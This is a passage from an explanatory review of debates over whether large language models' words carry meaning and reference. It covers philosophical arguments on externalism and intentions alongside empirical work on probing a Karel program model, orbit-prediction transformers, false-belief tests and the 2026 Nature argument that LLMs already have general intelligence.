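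Suppose Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read that one mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. His message is still about Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is the externalist view of reference, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s. If beliefs determined reference, the message would be about Gödel, and it would be true. Putnam's other well-known example is a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, because her word "beech" still refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

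A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Bender and Koller say the model gets only form, but the name "Peano" in a logic textbook is a form that people have used to refer to Peano, whether or not the model can know this. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. They think the way chatbots converse is some evidence that they do, but they don't claim this is decisive.

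The last example is Izzy, an imagined man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, which he learns to use fluently. Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, so isolation from the world isn't enough to prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so he might have something else that reference needs and a model lacks.

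Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models understand anything. Luke's word refers to Peano although he knows almost nothing about him, and reference could require just as little of a model. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn the relation between words and things. The argument does challenge the idea that readers supply all the meaning, because if "Peano" in a chatbot's answer refers to Peano, a reader who takes it that way isn't projecting.

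### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that LLMs have none. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require a minimal, implicit intention of this kind, such as a child might have, and they leave open whether models can have it.

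Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that specific intentions are necessary as well. In one example, Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention fixes what "bat" means here, even though her listeners would more naturally interpret it as a baseball bat. They extend this to all words, since any string of letters could mean endlessly many things under different conventions.

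Their case that models lack even implicit intentions is weaker. They argue partly that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true of the vector that enters the network. But as Millière and Buckner explain, giving a word like "bank" a single fixed vector was a defect of older models, and attention lets a transformer represent each token differently depending on the words around it. So a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, much as Sita has two concepts, though it remains an open question whether such states ever amount to intentions.

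The conclusion is also hard to believe. A chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly might answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about which kind of bat this sentence concerns. In their view, readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they choose the animal because that reading is more likely to teach them something. This pure form of the projection charge explains why people read the sentence as they do, but not why sentences read this way so often turn out to be true. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from people writing about the animal, which gives the word's history much the role that Mandelkern and Linzen say it has.

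Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to a related proposal by imagining a community whose sentences have the same statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would presumably be identical to one trained on English. An externalist can accept this and say that the two models' words refer to different things, as on Twin Earth. It is also unclear how people could mean something so different and still have reason to write the same sentences equally often.

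Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that requiring communicative intentions excludes LLMs "by definitional fiat". Leighton is criticising the philosopher Paul Grice's account, on which a speaker intends the audience to form a belief partly by recognising that intention. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has no such complex intention. This is a good objection to making Grice's conditions a requirement for using language, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, which a two-year-old could have. Leighton agrees that models lack intentions but holds that their sentences get their meaning from public use, where people draw inferences from the sentences, challenge them and correct them.

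### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner connect these arguments to older debates about minds and machines. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an enormous table its programmers prepared in advance. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead isn't intelligent, which means that conversing well isn't enough for intelligence. Neural networks can memorise a great deal, so Millière and Buckner take "LLMs are Blockheads" as a null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. They think the evidence already shows that models do more than look things up.

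In another old debate, some linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argued that no amount of exposure to language could teach grammar to a learner without innate knowledge of it. The fluency of LLMs counts heavily against this, but not against the weaker claim that *children* need innate knowledge, because children hear far less language than a model is trained on.

When discussing meaning, Millière and Buckner avoid the word "understanding" and distinguish inferential competence, which covers defining, paraphrasing, translating and drawing conclusions, from referential competence, which covers connecting words to things, as in recognising a chair or fetching a hammer. Piantadosi and Hill's argument supports inferential competence. Inherited reference doesn't provide referential competence, since Luke couldn't pick Peano out of a photograph. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard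 (2025) goes further than most and argues that LLMs have both inferential and referential semantics, with causes inside and outside the model.

The redescription fallacy isn't limited to training objectives, since any simpler description of a system can lead people to deny that it has some ability. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, and it produces harmony. A brain, similarly, is a collection of firing neurons. "It only predicts the next word" may be just as accurate about a base model, but it leaves out how the model makes its predictions. Millière and Buckner accept that such a description can count against an ability, given evidence that no system fitting the description could have that ability. The argument from form is an attempt to provide that evidence.

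There is some reason to think that a model can predict better by doing more than memorizing. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better to remember "prime numbers" than the numbers themselves. A model that predicts many descriptions of physical events might likewise do best by representing the events. But training may not produce a representation just because it would be useful, and a model might get by with shortcuts.

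Millière and Buckner leave this to experiment, along with whether models can intend to use words as their community does. In 2024 they doubted that LLMs had stable communicative intentions, partly because the models couldn't plan over long periods. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks. Their other reason was that a model will give facts about birds when prompted to be a scientist and deny that birds exist when prompted to be a conspiracy theorist. Further conversation can't easily show whether anything stable underlies both answers, because a good enough Blockhead could produce the same conversation. Researchers have to find out what a model represents as it writes, and whether changing that representation changes what it writes.

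## What tests of the models show, and the countercharge of human-centred bias

### Fluency and thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that what a machine says is a poor guide to how well it thinks. People usually judge each other's thinking this way, and among people it works well enough. The paper distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge, some grasp of what other people think, and keeping track of events in a story.

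The case for separating language from thought comes from studies of the human brain. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Strokes that damage this network provide stronger evidence, because they show what people can do without it. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet they can still play chess, do sums and reason about causes. Semantic dementia has roughly the opposite effect. Patients can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange.

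Mahowald and colleagues name two mistaken inferences. The first, which ELIZA's users made, is that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. The second is that whatever is bad at thinking must be bad at language, as when a critic takes a model's poor arithmetic to show that it hasn't learned English. The two are contrapositives, so a sceptic who rejects the first can't rely on the second.

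The brain evidence shows that language and thought can work separately in people, so fluency alone doesn't prove thought. But it doesn't establish the same separation in an LLM, which learned whatever ability it has in either from the same text. Mahowald and colleagues accept that people put much of their knowledge into words and that a model could learn a good deal of it from text.

They judged that the models available to them, up to GPT-4, had close to human formal competence in English. One small model, trained on about as much language as a child hears, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence was uneven. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits, and models wrote things like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Some models recognised "the better the syntax, the better the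 semantics" as good English but, when told that the syntax was better, didn't reliably infer that the semantics was too.

The verdict on functional competence is now badly out of date, most obviously in mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann report that DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, reached silver-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Other models reached gold in 2025, and language models have produced correct proofs for some open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus grant this, but they cite the mathematician Terence Tao in adding that the models found these proofs mostly by searching through and recombining existing techniques.

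Generous reading can't explain these results, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. It's also hard to see how surface cues like those BERT exploited could lead a model through a new olympiad problem. Mahowald and colleagues' doubt that word prediction alone would be enough holds up better, since current systems also have a great deal of other training. But a proof is valid whether or not its author meant to convince anyone, so none of this bears on communicative intent.

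### A robot on a grid

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so researchers often train small models on data they fully control. Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles, in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). Their programs contained five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

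They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the text gave five pairs of grids, written out square by square, showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. The model's only task was to predict the next token, but to predict a program well it had to work out which commands would turn the first grid of each pair into the second. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

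Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model kept track of the robot while writing programs. They trained probes to predict, from the model's internal states, the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The simplest probe reached an average accuracy of 63% and the most powerful 82%. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose in close correlation with the model's ability to write correct programs.

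A probe might learn to trace programs by itself, using model states that contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn right" made the robot move forward and "move" made it turn left. They reran every program under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new positions from the same internal states as before. If those states held only the grids and commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. For the probe of middling power, accuracy fell from 79% to 67%, so the states fit the real meanings better than the invented ones. For the most powerful probe, it fell only from 82% to 76%. The evidence that the states reflect the real meanings is the size of these drops, so the headline figure of 82% overstates it.

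They also found that the model held some information about where the robot would be after commands it hadn't written yet, and suggest that the model encodes what it "intends" to say. The evidence for this is weak. Guessing that nothing will change is right 84% of the time one step ahead, more often than any probe. Two steps ahead, the best probe is right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for that guess. Even a clear result would show only planning, not communicative intent, which is an aim to get something across to somebody.

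Reading a state from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. An earlier experiment, which Jin and Rinard cite, tested this in a model trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game. The experimenters located the model's record of the board, edited it, and found that the model's next moves fitted the edited board. The model's representation therefore affected its output, at least in that small domain.

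The Karel result refutes Bender and Koller's argument only if the pairs of grids count as form. The grids are strings of tokens like the rest of the training text, and no actual robot was involved. But Bender and Koller withheld sample inputs and outputs from their Java learner because these are evidence of what a program means, and Jin and Rinard supplied five of each per program. By Bender and Koller's standard, then, this model had evidence about meaning, so the result does not refute their argument. It does refute the condition they attached to unit tests, that a developer must equip the learner to recognise and interpret them, because nobody told this model which tokens were inputs and it still learned something about the states between input and output.

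This defence of the argument has a drawback. If a string counts as more than form because it records what happens when someone carries out the instructions in another string, a lot of ordinary English counts too. A recipe, for example, lists the ingredients, gives instructions and describes the resulting cake.

### Orbits without gravity

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a model that predicts planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits, written as sequences of coordinates. It learned to predict trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses, but Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned something like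 Newton's laws or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

Their method is to give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and see how it extrapolates. A model that has learned the underlying system should treat two situations alike when the system is in the same state. In the simplest case each answer is 0 or 1. Write φ(*x*) for the state that an input *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) for the model's answer after it has adapted to the new data. Over many small datasets, they measure two probabilities:

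- *Respecting state*: the chance that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*).
- *Distinguishing state*: the chance that *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x′*) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*).

Both are needed because a model that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. This test measures only what the model does, whereas an ordinary probe can find information that the model never uses.

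For orbits, Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the test, in which the state consists of quantities such as relative positions, velocities and masses. The model showed little tendency to extrapolate from these quantities. They also trained it further on a small set of correct gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were nonsensical laws of gravity that differed for each slice of the data. Models trained on Othello tended to rely on which moves were legal next instead of on the whole board. This is compatible with the editing experiment, because a model can keep a record of the board and use it to choose moves, but still rely on something cruder when it has to learn a new task.

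These results refute the idea that a model which predicts well must have learned why things happen, but they don't show that prediction can't lead to such knowledge. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the failure had more mundane causes. It reports that the trained model had a poor map of space. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token started training as an unrelated random vector, so the model had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After 20 billion tokens it had only partly done so, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a model that can't recover distances reliably is unlikely to learn the law of gravity.

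Liu and colleagues gave the model plain numbers instead of bins and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Next they restricted it to the most recent positions. Over a short enough interval, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current position and the one before. Without a long history to fit a curve to, the model developed internal representations of force.

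This answers Vafa and colleagues well, although Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. A short window builds in an assumption that Newton's law happens to satisfy. Most LLMs have long windows and work with tokens, as the unsuccessful model did, though words, unlike that model's tokens, aren't slices of a continuous scale. Whether prediction produces a model of the world seems to depend on details like these, so neither side can settle the question by citing the training objective. These results don't bear on communicative intent, because planetary orbits aren't attempts to communicate.

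### Failing and succeeding in unhuman ways

Sceptics accuse their opponents of seeing human traits where there are none. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe the opposite error, which they call anthropocentric bias. It has two forms. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something incidental to the test caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't work the way a person would.

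An example of the first comes from a well-known test of whether a child can track other people's beliefs. Someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 got this right. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study which traced many such errors to the model's failure to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. When the experimenters spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared, so the errors don't prove that the model had only memorised the test.

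So the test had partly measured something other than belief tracking. Bender and Koller might still cite the result in their favour, because the model lacked knowledge of what transparent things look like, a gap they would expect in a learner that has only read about them. Mahowald and colleagues mention a clearer case. GPT-2 seemed to have trouble matching verbs to subjects in certain complicated sentences, but a second look at the data showed that people have trouble with the same sentences.

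The second form of bias is harder to identify, because an unfamiliar method is sometimes a real warning. Mitchell and Krakauer worried that a machine might pass a human test by a different method from the one people use. That worry is fair if the method fails when conditions change, as BERT's did, but it is prejudice if the only complaint is that people don't do it that way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer a fair criticism, because the fault they describe is overconfidence, which would be a fault in any kind of mind. In the experiment they describe, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, though, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even if the input flagged the uncertainty.

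### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego made the countercharge in its boldest form. They argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that LLMs already have general intelligence by any standard that people would apply to each other. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. Chen and colleagues write that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

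Johnson, writing for their university, sorts the evidence into tiers. The lowest includes holding an adequate conversation, and the next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discoveries, which Johnson doesn't require because few people make them. Johnson mentions that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. If people read minds into fluent text by reflex, we would expect this result whether or not GPT-4.5 understood anything. The olympiad results don't have this weakness, so in this respect they are better evidence as well as harder to achieve.

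The olympiad results also bear on the parrot objection, at least as Johnson presents it, which is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Olympiads set new problems every year and models have solved them, so this version has failed. A sceptic could reply that solving them is still only interpolation between known examples. But as a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points out, it's hard to say what interpolation means here. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly every new input lies outside the region that the training examples span. Bender's own objection was different. She and her co-authors wrote that models combine words "without any reference to meaning", which could be true even of a system that solved every problem it was given.

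*Nature* later published a reply, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), that rejects the comparison with people. Vannacci argues that science can't yet explain how human minds work, so intelligence is the only explanation available for people's intelligent behaviour. LLMs are different because engineers built them and know that they run on "statistical optimization of token prediction", which Vannacci considers enough to explain what they do. On this view, showing that a machine has general intelligence would require behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

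Nothing could meet this condition, because even people would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Vannacci also overstates what engineers know. Treating token prediction as a full explanation repeats the redescription fallacy. Jin and Rinard built a small model and wrote its training data, but they still needed experiments to find out whether it tracked a robot on a grid. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

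The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the comments at Daily Nous. Since a look-up table like Blockhead's could give all the right answers, behaviour is only evidence, and how much it proves depends on what else one knows about its source. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but shouldn't trust the glance after learning that the shop also stocks convincing fakes. That seems right, and it isn't bias. But it means the evidence has to include what researchers find inside the models, and those findings make the look-up table look less and less like a fair comparison. Jin and Rinard trained their model only on programs of six commands or more, so it couldn't have looked up the shorter ones in the test.

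Chen and colleagues largely accept critics' objection that LLMs have no goals of their own, a concession that matters a great deal to Bender and Koller's argument, but they deny that intelligence requires goals. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked. *Six misconceptions about large language models* similarly separates competence at tasks from agency. An oracle that was always right but never wanted to tell anyone anything would have general intelligence by the standard of the *Nature* article, but no communicative intents by Bender and Koller's.
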